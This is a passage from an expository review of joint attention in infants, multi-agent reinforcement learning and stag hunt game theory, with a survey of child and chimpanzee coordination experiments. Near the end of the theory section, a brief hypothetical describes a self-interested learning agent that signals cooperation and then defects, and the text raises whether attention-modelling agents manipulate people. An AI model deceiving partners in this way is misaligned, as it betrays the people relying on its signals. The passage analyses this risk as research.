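# Joint attention as a foundation for cooperation between learning agents and humans

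## What joint attention is, in children and in learning machines

Joint attention occurs when two parties attend to the same thing and each is aware that the other is doing so. Developmental psychologists have studied it in infants for half a century, because much of what children learn from other people seems to start with it. More recently, researchers have built versions of it into artificial agents that learn to work together.

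A baby watches a toy on a string that his mother is holding. When she sets it moving, he smiles and looks from the toy to her face and back again. Montagut-Asunción, D’Ocon-Giménez and Pastor-Cerezuela (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Joint Attention and Behavioral Request in Infancy*, give this as a typical case of joint attention. They take the looks back and forth as evidence that the baby understands that he and his mother share an interest in the toy.

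Gaze following and parallel attention each lack part of joint attention. If the mother looks at the toy and the baby turns to see what she is looking at, he has followed her gaze to find something interesting, but he may not know that she has noticed him looking. If the toy squeaks and both turn to it at once, neither paying attention to the other, they are in parallel attention because they attend to the same thing without any shared awareness of it.

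Researchers disagree about how much awareness makes attention joint. *Analysis of the cognitive processes involved in creating and sustaining cooperative group activity* takes up an example from the psychologists Carpenter and Liebal, in which two strangers sitting side by side at a film each know that the other is watching it. Carpenter and Liebal count this as parallel attention, which would become joint only if the two turned to each other at some point, say to smile at a line. Laing (2026), in *Is joint attention an essentially communicative relation?*, gives a harder case. John and Jane, in a lecture theatre, watch a dog playing outside while each covertly monitors the other watching it. John notices that Jane has noticed him, Jane notices that, and so on. However many layers of awareness they add, they are not watching the dog together. They would be if Jane caught John's eye, he nodded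 towards the dog and both smiled. On this view, joint attention requires some small act of communication. But if communicating means getting someone to recognise your intention, one-year-olds may not be capable of it. Laing therefore requires only the ability to catch and direct another's attention.

Siposova and Carpenter (2019), in *A new look at joint attention and common knowledge*, think that the term covers a cluster of different processes, which they sort into levels, from monitoring someone's attention to fully shared attention. The definition given at the start falls somewhere in the middle, since it requires awareness on both sides but leaves open whether a smile or a nod is the only way to establish it.

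*Detecting joint attention events in mother-infant dyads* lists conflicting measures that researchers have used. More than a dozen studies count any moment when two people look at the same object, even if they never glance at each other. Others count eye contact and require no object. A study using the first measure may well have reported parallel attention as joint attention. Nilsson Gerholm, Kallioinen and von Rosen (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories and Sequential Analysis of Triadic Joint Attention*, used a stricter definition. One partner had to start the episode, both had to hold the focus for at least three seconds, and at least one had to show openly, by a look, a gesture or a word, that they were sharing it.

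Even a look back to the adult's face does not prove joint attention. Tomasello (2022) points out in *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* that a baby or an ape may only be checking that the adult is still there, or is not about to forbid the game. Varying what the partner does gives better evidence. In an experiment by Tomasello and his colleague Wolf, each subject watched a video with a person who looked at the subject either just as the video came on or later. Children afterwards chose to be closer to a partner who had looked at them at the start, while chimpanzees kept the same distance in both cases.

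### The first eighteen months

Research on joint attention begins with *The capacity for joint visual attention in the infant* (Scaife and Bruner, 1975), a short report on how well infants follow a change in an adult's gaze during their first year. According to *Gaze following*, some infants did so at two to four months, and all did by eleven months. *Attention, Joint Attention, and Social Cognition* (Mundy and Newell, 2007) credits the finding with making psychologists reconsider Jean Piaget's idea that infants are egocentric. The finding also indicated that people can share a point of reference before they share a language.

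Mundy and Newell distinguish two joint attention skills in infants. Responding to joint attention means following someone else's gaze or gesture to an object. Initiating joint attention means using eye contact or gestures to direct someone else to an object in order to share it. Responding helps children learn words, because when a parent names something new, the child can use the parent's gaze to narrow down what the word refers to. The two skills do not always develop together. Autism affects initiating much more than responding, and chimpanzees respond but show little sign of initiating. The label "responding to joint attention" is also awkward, because testers score it by whether the child looks to the right place, which a child can do without joint attention, through parallel attention or gaze following alone.

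Babies usually start following a gaze to nearby things at about three months, and over the rest of their first year they begin to follow it to things farther away or out of sight, according to *Moving developmental social neuroscience toward a second-person approach*. At 10 to 12 months they begin to understand that eyes are for seeing. Mundy and Newell describe a test of this in which an adult turns her head with her eyes either open or shut. Nine-month-olds followed the turn in both cases, but infants of 10 and 11 months rarely followed it when the eyes were shut. At about the same age, infants start pointing at things just to show them to someone.

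Montagut-Asunción and colleagues tracked 55 infants in Valencia through this period with a standard set of toys and games. The infants' average scores are below. The initiating and responding rows use different scales, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Behaviour | 8 months | 12 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiating: looks back and forth between toy and adult | 13.9 | 13.8 | 13.2 |
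| Initiating: points, shows or gives | 0.2 | 5.8 | 8.5 |
| Responding: follows a cue to something near | 70.5 | 77.8 | 92.8 |
| Responding: follows a cue to something distant | 14.3 | 68.9 | 85.7 |

Infants already check back to the adult's face by eight months and continue at about the same level, while pointing goes from almost nothing to a regular habit. Only 30 of the infants were still in the study at 18 months, though those who dropped out had scored much like the rest at the start. Sources disagree about when joint attention develops. Qaraqe, Varghese and colleagues (2026), in *Joint attention in autism*, describe both initiating and responding as well developed by nine months, which fits the figures for looking back and forth but not those for pointing.

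According to Tomasello's theory of shared intentionality (the ability and motive to share goals and attention as a "we"), joint attention emerges all at once at 9 to 12 months, together with imitation and simple cooperative games. Moll, Pueschel and colleagues (2021), in *Sharing Experiences in Infancy*, interpret the evidence as suggesting that it develops gradually from the face-to-face exchanges of early infancy. The best data come from Salter and Carpenter (2025), in *The Developmental Origins of Joint Attention*, who tested 25 infants every month from 6 to 10 months. A toy lit up, moved or made a noise beside an experimenter who kept his eyes on the infant and gave no sign of noticing it. Salter and Carpenter counted a bid for joint attention only if the infant looked from the toy to an adult's face and also smiled or made a sound about it. Eleven of the 25 infants had done this by six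 months, 18 by seven, 23 by eight and all of them by nine. There was no significant jump between one month and the next, though a sample of 25 could easily miss a small one. Infants made more bids in these tests than in ordinary play with their mothers, which may be why studies of free play have tended to find a later start.

An infant may seek an adult's attention for its own sake or as a means to something else, a distinction that will also matter for machines. An infant who looks from a stopped toy to an adult may want to share interest in the toy, or may want the adult to start it again. Montagut-Asunción and colleagues score the latter separately, as a behavioural request, though the looks can be the same.

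### How an agent learns from reward

Following a gaze, at least, does not seem to require an understanding of other minds. *Infants Learn to Follow Gaze in Stages* (Silverstein, Feng and colleagues, 2021) builds on work by Nagai and colleagues, who used social reinforcement to teach a robot to follow gaze. Some psychologists think infants learn it in the same low-level way, while others think infants must be sensitive from birth to an adult's intention to communicate.

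Reinforcement learning is the engineering version of this kind of training. The agent may be a robot, or just a program that moves a figure around a simulated room. It goes through the same loop thousands or millions of times: it receives an observation, takes an action and gets a number, the reward. Say the room holds a ball, a box and a lamp, and the reward is 1 for touching the ball and 0 for anything else. At first the agent moves at random. When it happens to touch the ball, the training procedure makes the moves that led there a little more probable, and after enough repetitions the agent goes straight to the ball. What the procedure tries to maximise is the expected sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less:

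r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a number a little below 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps later is worth 0.81. The designer picks the reward but doesn't tell the agent how to behave. The agent learns whatever behaviour earns the reward, which may not be what the designer intended.

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) puts several such learners in the same environment, which makes the problem harder in two ways. First, each agent's best move depends on what the others do, and the others keep changing as they learn, so a behavior that worked earlier may stop working. Second, the number of possible joint moves grows quickly as agents are added. With five possible moves each, two agents have 25 joint moves and four agents have 625. If the box is so heavy that two agents must lift it at the same moment to get the reward, they will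 seldom succeed by random trial. In *Joint Attention for Multi-Agent Coordination and Social Learning*, Lee, Jaques and colleagues (2021) proposed joint attention as a way to reduce this search.

In many neural networks, attention is a set of weights, one for each part of the input, that add up to one. This set is called the attention map. Suppose an agent's map is 0.8 for a ball, 0.1 for a box and 0.1 for a lamp. The rest of the network then receives a blend of eight-tenths of the numerical description of the ball and one-tenth each of the descriptions of the box and the lamp. The weights come from scores that the network computes afresh for every observation. A common method raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by their total. Scores of 2.08, 0 and 0 become about 8, 1 and 1, which gives weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Training adjusts the scoring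 along with the rest of the network, so weight tends to go where it has helped to earn reward. In practice, the parts are often patches of an image rather than objects marked out in advance.

One way to compare two maps is to add up the gaps between their weights. If a second agent's weights are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the gaps add up to 1.4; if its map is the same as the first agent's, they add up to 0. Lee and colleagues trained their agents to make the difference between their maps small, and called the result joint attention. By the definition at the start, matching maps amount to parallel attention, because the weights can coincide without either agent having any information about the other's.

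### Where a network's attention differs from a child's

When a child attends to something, anyone in the room can see the child's eyes and head turn, which makes it possible to follow and share that attention. An agent's attention map, by contrast, is a list of numbers inside a program. Unless someone gives the agent a visible gaze, a partner watching it can see only where it goes and what it does.

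By default, therefore, the partner does not have access to an agent's attention map. Engineers have to feed the map to the other agent, train that agent to predict it, or display it to a person. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes a method that turns attention into a signal a new partner can observe, and ties it to objects. According to the paper, the tie is needed because agents that train together can learn to align their maps on an arbitrary spot unrelated to the task and use it as a cue to begin, which an agent from another training run could not interpret.

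The map may also fail to explain what the network does. In the example of the three objects, if the network describes the ball with the number 1 and the lamp with the number 50, the ball adds 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 to the blend and the lamp adds 0.1 × 50 = 5. The lamp has the larger effect on the blend despite its smaller weight, and later parts of the network may change the balance again. Gaze is not a perfect guide to attention in people either, but a parent who doubts that the baby is attending can say something about the toy and watch his face. Researchers can check a network in a similar way by changing the lamp, leaving the ball alone and seeing whether the agent acts differently.

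Infants and learning agents also differ in motive, if agents can be said to have motives. Infants often show people things without wanting anything further. An agent that directs a partner's attention because doing so has raised its reward is closer to an infant who wants an adult to restart a toy. Whether this is harmless depends on what the agent is rewarded for.

Three questions follow. Do agents that model a partner's attention cooperate better, and do they still do so when the partner is a stranger or a human? Are they easier to correct, meaning that people can stop or redirect them and they learn the right thing from the correction? Does the same ability make them better at manipulation, meaning covertly steering people's choices in ways that bypass their judgement or work against their interests?

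## Theories of why joint attention should help cooperation

Game theorists use the stag hunt, a story about two hunters, to study when people can risk relying on each other. Ana and Ben must each decide, without seeing what the other does, whether to hunt a stag or a hare. Catching a stag takes both of them and is worth 5 to each. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Either of them can catch a hare alone, which is worth 1.

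| | Ben hunts the stag | Ben hunts a hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana hunts the stag** | 5 each | Ana 0, Ben 1 |
| **Ana hunts a hare** | Ana 1, Ben 0 | 1 each |

If both hunt the stag, neither gains by switching alone. The same is true if both hunt hares, so they can get stuck there even though both would prefer the stag. Ana's best choice depends on how likely she thinks Ben is to hunt the stag. If she puts that probability at p, hunting the stag is worth 5p to her on average. She should therefore hunt it when p is above 0.2 if a hare is worth 1, but only when p is above 0.8 if a hare is worth 4.

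Ben has to make the same calculation about Ana. Suppose they are in parallel attention, meaning that both have seen the stag but neither knows that the other has. If hares are worth 4, Ana will probably take a hare, and Ben, guessing that she will, will take one too.

A look can change how likely one hunter thinks the other is to cooperate. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 0.5 probability that Ben will hunt the stag. Then he catches her eye and nods towards it. If he nods nine times in ten when he means to come and one time in ten when he doesn't, then in 100 such hunts he would nod and come 45 times, and nod and stay away 5 times. Ana's probability therefore rises to 0.9, which is enough for her to hunt the stag even when hares are worth 4. If he instead nods six times in ten when he isn't coming, it rises only to 0.6.

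Ben also has to mean it when he nods. In the table, a hunter who goes for a hare gets the same payoff whatever the other does, so Ben has no reason to nod and then desert Ana. If hares were easier to catch when Ana wasn't hunting them too, he would have a reason to mislead her.

### When "I saw that you saw" is not enough

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on without limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each know their instructor will be late but may think nobody else knows. When one of them mentions it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but the fact becomes common knowledge.

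Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that many layers of "I know that you know" can be very different from common knowledge. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, work through the argument with two generals planning an attack, and the same steps apply to the hunters.

Suppose a hare is worth 4 and there is a stag half the time, but only Ana can see whether there is one. When there is, her computer emails Ben's. His computer automatically confirms receipt, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message fails to arrive, which happens to one message in ten. Each hunter can see how many messages their own computer has sent.

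If Ben gets no email, the odds are ten to one that there is no stag, so he hunts a hare. Suppose Ana has seen a stag but her computer has received no confirmation. Either her message didn't arrive (probability 0.1), or it did and Ben's reply didn't (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). The chance that Ben got her message is therefore 0.09 out of 0.19, or about 0.47. Since he won't come without it, hunting the stag is worth at most about 2.4 to her, so she hunts a hare. If Ben has received one message and no answer to his reply, he is in the same position. He puts the chance that Ana got his reply at 0.47, and he knows that she won't come without it. The same reasoning applies however many messages they exchange, so they still hunt hares after twenty messages, even though Ana by then knows that Ben knows that Ana knows, many layers deep.

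The result depends on the value of the hare. If hares are worth 1, a probability of 0.47 is high enough, so Ana can go as soon as she sees the stag and Ben as soon as he gets one message. The result also depends on the confirmations, because Ana and Ben can cooperate more with fewer messages. Morris and Shin consider a simpler system with one message and no reply. Ana then thinks it 90 per cent likely that Ben got her message, which is above the 0.8 she needs, and Ben, once he has it, can count on her to go.

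Morris and Shin explain the difference with a weaker version of common knowledge called common p-belief, in which everyone believes the fact with probability at least p, believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on. When a single message arrives, the hunters have common 0.9-belief that there is a stag. With endless confirmations they never reach even common 0.5-belief, because whoever sent the last message thinks it was more likely lost than received.

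In Laing's example, John and Jane covertly watch each other watching a dog. Their situation resembles the email exchange, because every glance adds a layer and the latest one is always in doubt. Eye contact is more like the remark in the classroom, a single event that both people take part in and neither is likely to miss. The philosopher David Lewis traced common knowledge to public events of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought of the layers as conclusions people could draw from the event, so nobody has to work through them one by one. The email game is also a problem for the idea that communication is enough to make attention joint. *Analysis of the cognitive processes involved in creating and sustaining cooperative group* objects that every message that arrives in such an exchange communicates something, yet the matter is never fully in the open.

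In several experiments on close variants of these games, however, many people took the risk after a few messages (cited in Lederman, 2017, *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*). Lederman argues that the paradox depends on assuming that the players have common knowledge of each other's rationality, and that we should drop this assumption. Ana can then decide to go because she thinks any sensible person would come after three messages. This seems right about people, but Ana needs some idea of what a sensible partner would do, and she may not have one when her partner is a machine.

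Approximate common knowledge also helps people coordinate less when they have many options. Suppose the hunters could meet anywhere along a river, each wanted above all to be near the other, and the best place changed from day to day. In a model of this kind, Morris and Shin find that common p-belief about the best place is not enough for the hunters to coordinate on meeting there, however close p is to 1. The only stable arrangement is for both to go to the same place every day.

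### Shared intentionality

Game theory assumes that Ana and Ben can exchange looks and understand them. Tomasello's theory of shared intentionality tries to explain how people came to have this ability. *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera, 2017) starts its account about two million years ago, when early humans began to depend on foraging together. Because they needed partners to get food, they had a reason to care whether their partners ate. Partners formed joint goals with a role for each, pointed and mimed to coordinate, and avoided anyone who wouldn't share the catch fairly. From about 150,000 years ago, larger cultural groups built conventions, norms and institutions on these abilities.

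Moll and colleagues describe the mental abilities that the theory requires. A child must understand thoughts about thoughts, such as "you want me to attend to this". She must also think of the activity on two levels at once, as something "we" are doing and as separate roles and viewpoints within it. Ana would have to think "we are hunting the stag" and, within that, "I drive it and Ben waits". She would then know what Ben needs from her, which she could not learn from the payoffs alone.

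If these abilities evolved for foraging, it is odd that babies have them. Sarah Hrdy and Kristen Hawkes suggest that human mothers left their babies with other carers more than other ape mothers do, so babies who were good at winning attention did better. Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera accept this as part of the explanation, with abilities spreading both from infants to adults and from adults to infants. Joint attention may therefore have evolved partly because it helped babies get cared for.

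The theory includes a motive to share as well as the ability, and the motive changes when the stag is worth choosing. Suppose hares are worth 4 and Ana cares about Ben's catch as much as her own. If she goes for the stag, their total is 10 if he comes and 4 if he doesn't, since he still gets his hare. If she goes for a hare, the total is 4 if he has gone for the stag and 8 if he hasn't. The stag is the better choice when p is above 0.4, half the old threshold. Because 0.4 is less than 0.47, two such hunters could cooperate even in the email game. Morris and Shin prove a similar result for generals who each bear the cost when the other attacks alone.

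Laing doubts that one-year-olds can track nested layers of attention. Tomasello describes an infant attending to the adult's attention to her attention to the adult's attention, and so on, but adds that the infant doesn't think this through explicitly. Laing replies that this doesn't explain what it would mean to do so implicitly. The example of John and Jane also shows that tracking these layers would not be enough.

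### Levels of jointness

The hunters can illustrate Siposova and Carpenter's levels, of which there are four:

- **Monitoring attention:** Ana watches Ben watching the stag.
- **Common attention:** each watches the stag and knows that the other is watching it too.
- **Mutual attention:** they also attend to each other as possible partners.
- **Shared attention:** they communicate about it, for instance when Ben nods at the stag and Ana nods back.

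The definition of joint attention used here is already met at the second level, but Siposova and Carpenter do not consider attention at that level shared. *Taking the mystery away from shared intentionality* (Vincini, 2023) explains that, in their view, people can have common knowledge without sharing attention. To share it, they must relate to each other as "you", not as "he" or "she" as an observer would.

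Siposova's *Attending and knowing together* also distinguishes the levels by the obligations they can support. Carpenter (2009) gives the example of two people who have agreed to have lunch together. If one doesn't know where the restaurant is, the other should help, and neither can leave to eat with someone else without apologizing. On this view, Ben's nod both gives Ana evidence about what he will do and commits him to doing it, so if he then hunts a hare, he has let her down. Someone who minds letting a partner down will find the hare less attractive, which makes the nod more reliable.

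Reaching the higher levels takes more effort. In *Eyes on the Mind*, people looked at objects together with a virtual character. They needed little more than one gaze shift on average when only one side had to be aware that both were looking at the same object, but significantly more shifts and more time when both sides had to be aware of it.

Vincini mainly objects that Siposova and Carpenter ultimately explain sharing by a special feeling that they can't describe further. If sharing requires that feeling, engineers have no description from which to build it, though they can still build an agent that nods and takes on the commitment that goes with the nod.

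### Plans, interaction and habit

The philosopher Michael Bratman explains acting together without a special "we". As *We can work it out* (Fantasia, De Jaegher and Fasulo, 2014) summarizes his account, each person intends that they act together through individual plans that fit together, and all of this is common knowledge. If Ana plans to drive the stag down the valley and Ben plans to wait at the top, their plans don't fit, but their intention to hunt together gives each of them a reason to adjust. The account explains well what partners still have to work out after they have both chosen the stag, but it gives joint attention only a supporting role, since they could get the same common knowledge from a written plan.

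Fantasia and colleagues object that the planning in Bratman's account of cooperation is beyond babies. If cooperating requires a good understanding of other minds, it can't be how children acquire that understanding. Deborah Tollefsen has proposed a simpler version in which children use joint attention to see what a partner is trying to do while the partner is doing it. Bratman's account may still be right about adults.

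Fantasia and colleagues go further and defend an enactive account, on which cooperation is a property of the interaction itself and partners need not infer each other's thoughts. When someone gets on a crowded bus, the passengers shift to make room, each responding to the others' movements. The goal emerges as they move, without anyone proposing it or working out what the others believe. A researcher who tests children only on tasks with set goals and roles will miss this kind of cooperation.

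The stag hunt seems to count against this only because the hunters choose without seeing each other. Suppose Ana can set off towards the stag, watch whether Ben follows, and turn back if he doesn't, losing half a point. With hares worth 4, she gets 5 if he follows and 3.5 if he doesn't, so setting off is better when p, the probability that he follows, is above one third. When the hunters can respond to each other, they depend much less on common knowledge. This helps less if responses are hidden or mistimed. Morris and Shin describe generals without synchronised clocks whose messages may be slightly delayed. Since even a moment of fighting alone is very damaging, each waits for the other to start, and neither ever attacks.

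Learning accounts assume even less. In the 1990s Chris Moore and Valerie Corkum argued that babies could learn to follow gaze through reward. Adults tend to look at interesting things, so a baby who turns the same way often sees something interesting, and the adult's head turn becomes a cue. Cecilia Heyes has argued more broadly that general-purpose learning can produce much of what looks like mind-reading. Such a learner could do well in the stag hunt. Suppose Ben has come nine times in ten after eye contact and three times in ten without it. Hunting the stag has then been worth 4.5 to Ana on average after eye contact and 1.5 otherwise. Since a hare is worth 4, trial and error will teach her to hunt the stag after eye contact and a hare the rest of the time, without thinking about what Ben knows.

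Vincini extends this learning account from following gaze to sharing itself. When people experience things together, those things become linked, and one later brings the others to mind. A baby who has often laughed at a toy with his mother may expect her laugh when the toy lights up, and turn to her. On this view, their shared attention is a single process with parts in two people, and it requires neither layers of knowledge nor an indefinable feeling. Nilsson Gerholm and colleagues note that whether psychologists accept such an account affects which behaviours they count as joint attention. The learning account is hardest to apply to babies who show things to people for no further gain. Its defenders can answer that the adult's smile is the reward, but they then need to explain why a smile is so rewarding.

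### What the theories predict for artificial agents

Most of these theories are about people, but each implies something about what an artificial agent would need.

| Theory | Is matching attention enough? | Is mutual awareness needed? | Must a cooperative motive be added? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt reasoning | Only when going it alone pays little | Yes, or something close to it, when going it alone pays well | No, but it lowers the risk |
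| Shared intentionality | No | Yes | Yes |
| Interlocking plans | No | Yes, though it need not come from attention | Only an intention to act together |
| Enactive | No, the agents must respond to each other | Not as beliefs about beliefs | No, a common goal can emerge |
| Learning | Yes, if it has led to reward | No | No, any reward will do |

Researchers could test some of these predictions by varying the value of the hare. Two agents that merely attend to the same things may do fine when hares are worth 1, so any benefit of mutual awareness should appear mainly when hares are worth 4. Finding no benefit in the easier game would therefore be weak evidence about the harder one.

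A new partner may not use the cues that an agent learned in training. An agent that can work out what the partner has noticed should cope better than one that relies on those cues alone. Some researchers try to give agents this ability through an attention schema, which is an agent's learned model of its own attention that it may be able to apply to others.

Morris and Shin expected computer programs to coordinate more easily than people because a program reliably follows its rule. If the rule is to hunt the stag after one message, Ben's program does so regardless of confirmations. Learning agents also follow a fixed rule once trained, but training selects that rule for the reward it brings, and an agent rewarded only for its own catch may have learned to choose the safe option.

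An agent that is good at reading its partner's attention may also have learned to deceive. Suppose Ana and Ben can hunt a stag together, but a hare is worth 6 to Ben whenever Ana is away chasing the stag. An agent in Ben's place that is rewarded for its own catch does best by nodding to agree to the stag hunt and then going after the hare, for as long as Ana believes the nod. An agent that reads Ana's attention equally well but is rewarded for their combined catch does better by keeping its word, because it would get 10 for hunting the stag with her and 6 for taking the hare.

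## Experiments on how children coordinate with a partner

Psychologists have had children play the stag hunt for stickers and sweets with a partner who looks at some of them before they choose. If those children choose the stag more often, joint attention may be the reason, or they may have worked out from the look what the partner was going to do, or they may have liked the partner for seeming friendly. To tell these explanations apart, one has to check what the partner did with the other children.

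### A look before the choice

Wyman, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2012), in *Non-verbal communication enables children's coordination in a "Stag Hunt" game*, tested 48 four-year-olds. A child and an adult, each with one wooden block, sat at the lower end of three sloping tubes. On most rounds a plain sticker rolled down each player's tube, which the player could keep by plugging a hole near the end with the block. On a few rounds a better prize, a nicer sticker and a ball for each of them, also rolled down the middle tube. That tube's wider hole took both blocks to plug, so a child who tried alone lost everything. A barrier hid where the adult put her block, and the players had to keep quiet because a teddy bear was asleep.

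When the better, shared prize came out, the adult always looked at the prizes. With half the children she also made eye contact, raised her eyebrows and smiled slightly. On the first of these rounds, 19 of the 23 children she made eye contact with went for the shared prize, compared with 11 of the 23 others. Wyman and her colleagues used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find a significant result, but a two-tailed test on the same counts still gives a p-value of about 0.03.

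Children in both groups could see that the adult had noticed the prize, so this can't explain the difference. Children who didn't get the look were in something close to parallel attention with the adult. The look added mutual awareness, but it also added a smile and perhaps a message such as "let's get that one". Wyman and colleagues accept that they can't separate the effect of joint attention from that of the message. They also can't rule out an effect of friendliness, since the adult didn't smile at the other children.

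The children who got no look from their partner don't seem to have chosen at random. Of the 22 whose choices counted in both test rounds, 19 made the same choice both times, apparently because some trusted a silent partner and others didn't.

*Communicative eye contact signals a commitment to cooperate for young children* (Siposova, Tomasello and Carpenter, 2018) compared two kinds of eye contact. In the first study, 72 five-year-olds rolled marbles down tubes to knock over boxes, and the big prize was too heavy for one marble. Each child's partner was a puppet, and the experimenter made the eye contact with her face beside it. With half the children, she opened her eyes wide and raised her eyebrows. With the rest, she kept a neutral face and met the child's eyes only in passing, as her gaze moved to a point slightly to one side. Of the 36 children in each group, 28 tried for the big prize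 after the expressive look and 17 after the passing one. The second rate, 47 per cent, was almost the same as among the children in Wyman's study who got no look.

The look seems to matter because it is recognisably meant for the child, not simply because it involves eye contact. It didn't need to come with a smile, since Siposova and her colleagues excluded sessions in which the experimenter had accidentally smiled. Such a look is an ostensive cue, a signal that a message is meant for the person receiving it. Ostensive cues don't have to involve the eyes. Moore, Liebal and Tomasello (2013), in *Three-year-olds understand communicative intentions without language*, found that three-year-olds could understand a new kind of communicative act made without words, gestures or gaze. They concluded that eye contact may help to start an exchange but isn't necessary to keep it going.

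However, children in this study may again have responded to information rather than to joint attention. A small screen partly blocked the puppet's view of the big prize, so the child couldn't be sure that the puppet knew about it. The child could have learned from the wide-eyed look that the puppet saw the prize, and that alone was a good reason to expect cooperation. To test this, a third person could whisper to the child that the puppet can see the prize, giving the child the information without any shared awareness of it. If whispering worked as well as the look, joint attention would have added nothing.

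The study also excluded another 44 children who had started it, 13 of them because they broke the rules by letting their partner know what they were going to do. In real life, children would presumably do this, and the look would matter less.

### A look as a promise

According to the theories in the previous section, Ben's nod can be evidence of what he will do or a commitment to do it. Siposova and her colleagues tried to distinguish these two possibilities in a second study, in which the partner let the child down.

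The children were now six and seven, and they knew that their adult partner could see both options. Each player could stay on a "beach" and get a small picture of a bird, or both could jump into a "lake" and win better stickers. Before choosing, they looked at each other through a tube, so the child saw only the area around the adult's eyes. The adult gave either the wide-eyed look or a neutral one, with the corners of her mouth slightly raised in both cases, and then stayed on the beach. The researchers analysed only the 72 children who jumped, because the others had no reason to complain.

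After the wide-eyed look, 47 per cent of the children protested that she should have done what she had communicated, compared with 17 per cent after the neutral look. When asked later, three-quarters of each group said they had expected her to jump, so the difference lay in whether they thought she had broken her word. About half of the children who got the wide-eyed look responded by raising their eyebrows or nodding. These children tended to protest more than those who did not respond (11 of 16 against 6 of 18), though the difference could be due to chance.

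The measure somewhat favours this result, because a protest counted only if the child referred to something the adult had communicated, and children who had received a neutral look had less to refer to. The difference was also weaker (39 per cent against 17) for protests made before the experimenter began asking questions. During training, the adult had said several times that she would jump and then hadn't, while the other experimenter encouraged the children to correct her. Both groups had this training, so it can't explain the difference between them, but children without it might have said much less.

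The look had almost no effect on what these children chose. Seven stayed on the beach after the wide-eyed look and eight after the neutral one, so more than 80 per cent jumped in both cases. Siposova and colleagues had made the lake attractive so that enough children would have something to protest about. Still, stag hunt reasoning predicts this result when the hare is worth so little.

Younger children understand promises made in words. In research that Siposova and colleagues cite, three-year-olds who had agreed aloud to play together protested when a partner deliberately stopped. When others had to leave such a game themselves, they sometimes acknowledged it or even apologised. Siposova and colleagues found that older children can treat raised eyebrows much like a spoken promise, provided the game has already made clear what the eyebrows could mean.

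### Children and chimpanzees when the risk goes up

In these experiments an adult followed a script. In *Coordination strategies of chimpanzees and human children in a Stag Hunt game*, Duguid, Wyman and colleagues (2014) instead let pairs of four-year-olds coordinate on their own, and compared them with pairs of chimpanzees.

In the easy version, each of 40 children was taking rice puffs from a box when gummy bears appeared at the other end of the room, with a loud ticking. Two children had to pull ropes at the same time to get the sweets, and a child who left the rice puffs lost them. The chimpanzees had played a similar game in an earlier study. Both species succeeded nearly every time, almost without communicating beforehand. One player set off and the other followed, much as Ana could set off towards the stag and see whether Ben came too.

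For the hard version, with 48 other children and 10 chimpanzees, Duguid and her colleagues made the hare more valuable and removed the sounds that signaled the stag's arrival. In half the trials, a long barrier also kept the players from seeing each other until both had reached the stag. With these changes, a player who set off for the stag could no longer count on the partner to follow.

| | Easy version | Hard version |
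|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees: both went for the stag | 91% | 53% |
| Children: both went for the stag | 96% | 85% |
| Chimpanzees: either one communicated before leaving the hare | never | never |
| Children: either one spoke while both were still at the hare | 4% | 48% |

The drop in the children's success was not statistically significant. Before moving, the children mostly gave information about the prize, such as "the balls are there!" (the gummy bears were inside red balls). Once they had left, they switched to orders such as "Hurry up!". The chimpanzees sometimes called or gestured, but only when one was already waiting at the stag. They looked round more often in the hard version, but just as much when the barrier hid the partner as when it didn't, so they may have been checking on the food.

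Duguid and her colleagues conclude that the children were establishing mutual knowledge of the stag. A remark called out in a shared room could do that, like the single message that worked better than endless confirmations in the email game. But the researchers didn't stop the children from talking, so they can't show that talking kept success high. Pairs succeeded in 85 per cent of the hard trials but spoke beforehand in only 48 per cent, so they must have succeeded without such talk in at least 37 per cent. Many children seem to have just trusted that their partner would come.

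The species are also hard to compare because chocolate cereal may not tempt a child as much as a bottle of fruit syrup tempts a chimpanzee. If the chimpanzees had more to lose, going for the stag less often may have been sensible. But caution can't be the whole explanation, because the chimpanzees didn't simply settle for the hare together. In 32 per cent of the hard trials, one went for the stag while the other stayed behind, up from 7 per cent in the easy version, so they also got worse at coordinating.

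### When a partner stops

Researchers can also study what children think they are doing with a partner by having the partner stop. Warneken, Chen and Tomasello (2006), in *Cooperative Activities in Young Children and Chimpanzees*, did this with 16 children aged 18 months, 16 aged 24 months, and three young human-raised chimpanzees. They used four activities for two players. In one, a player had to push up a cylinder and hold it there while the other took a toy out. In another, the two bounced a block on a small trampoline. Partway through, the adult stopped playing for 15 seconds and just looked at the child.

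Every child tried at least once to get their partner going again, by pointing at the apparatus, pushing it towards him or saying something like "Lift it". On average they did so in about six interruptions out of ten at both ages, though the older children used words far more. None of the chimpanzees tried in any of their 22 interruptions. Mostly they tried to get the food alone or wandered off, and the trampoline didn't interest them. After getting the toy out of the apparatus, 30 of the 32 children put it back at least once, apparently because they wanted to play again.

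The study tested only three chimpanzees, too few to establish what the species can do, and the researchers couldn't reliably score where the animals were looking, so they may have missed a subtle appeal to the partner. They note that in two earlier studies, chimpanzees with long practice physically pulled a partner into place. The children's behaviour is also ambiguous. A child who prods a partner may want to resume the shared activity, or may only be using the partner as a tool, as an infant might look at an adult only to get a stopped toy moving.

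A follow-up study, *Collaborative partner or social tool?* (Warneken, Gräfenhain and Tomasello, 2012), tested the explanation that children treat a partner as a tool. It involved 24 children aged 27 months. In half the games the child needed the adult, and in the others, such as rolling toy trains down side-by-side ramps, each could play alone. The adult stopped playing either because something prevented her from going on, for instance when she knocked her train off the ramp and said "whoops", or because she chose to, putting the train down and saying "Well, no".

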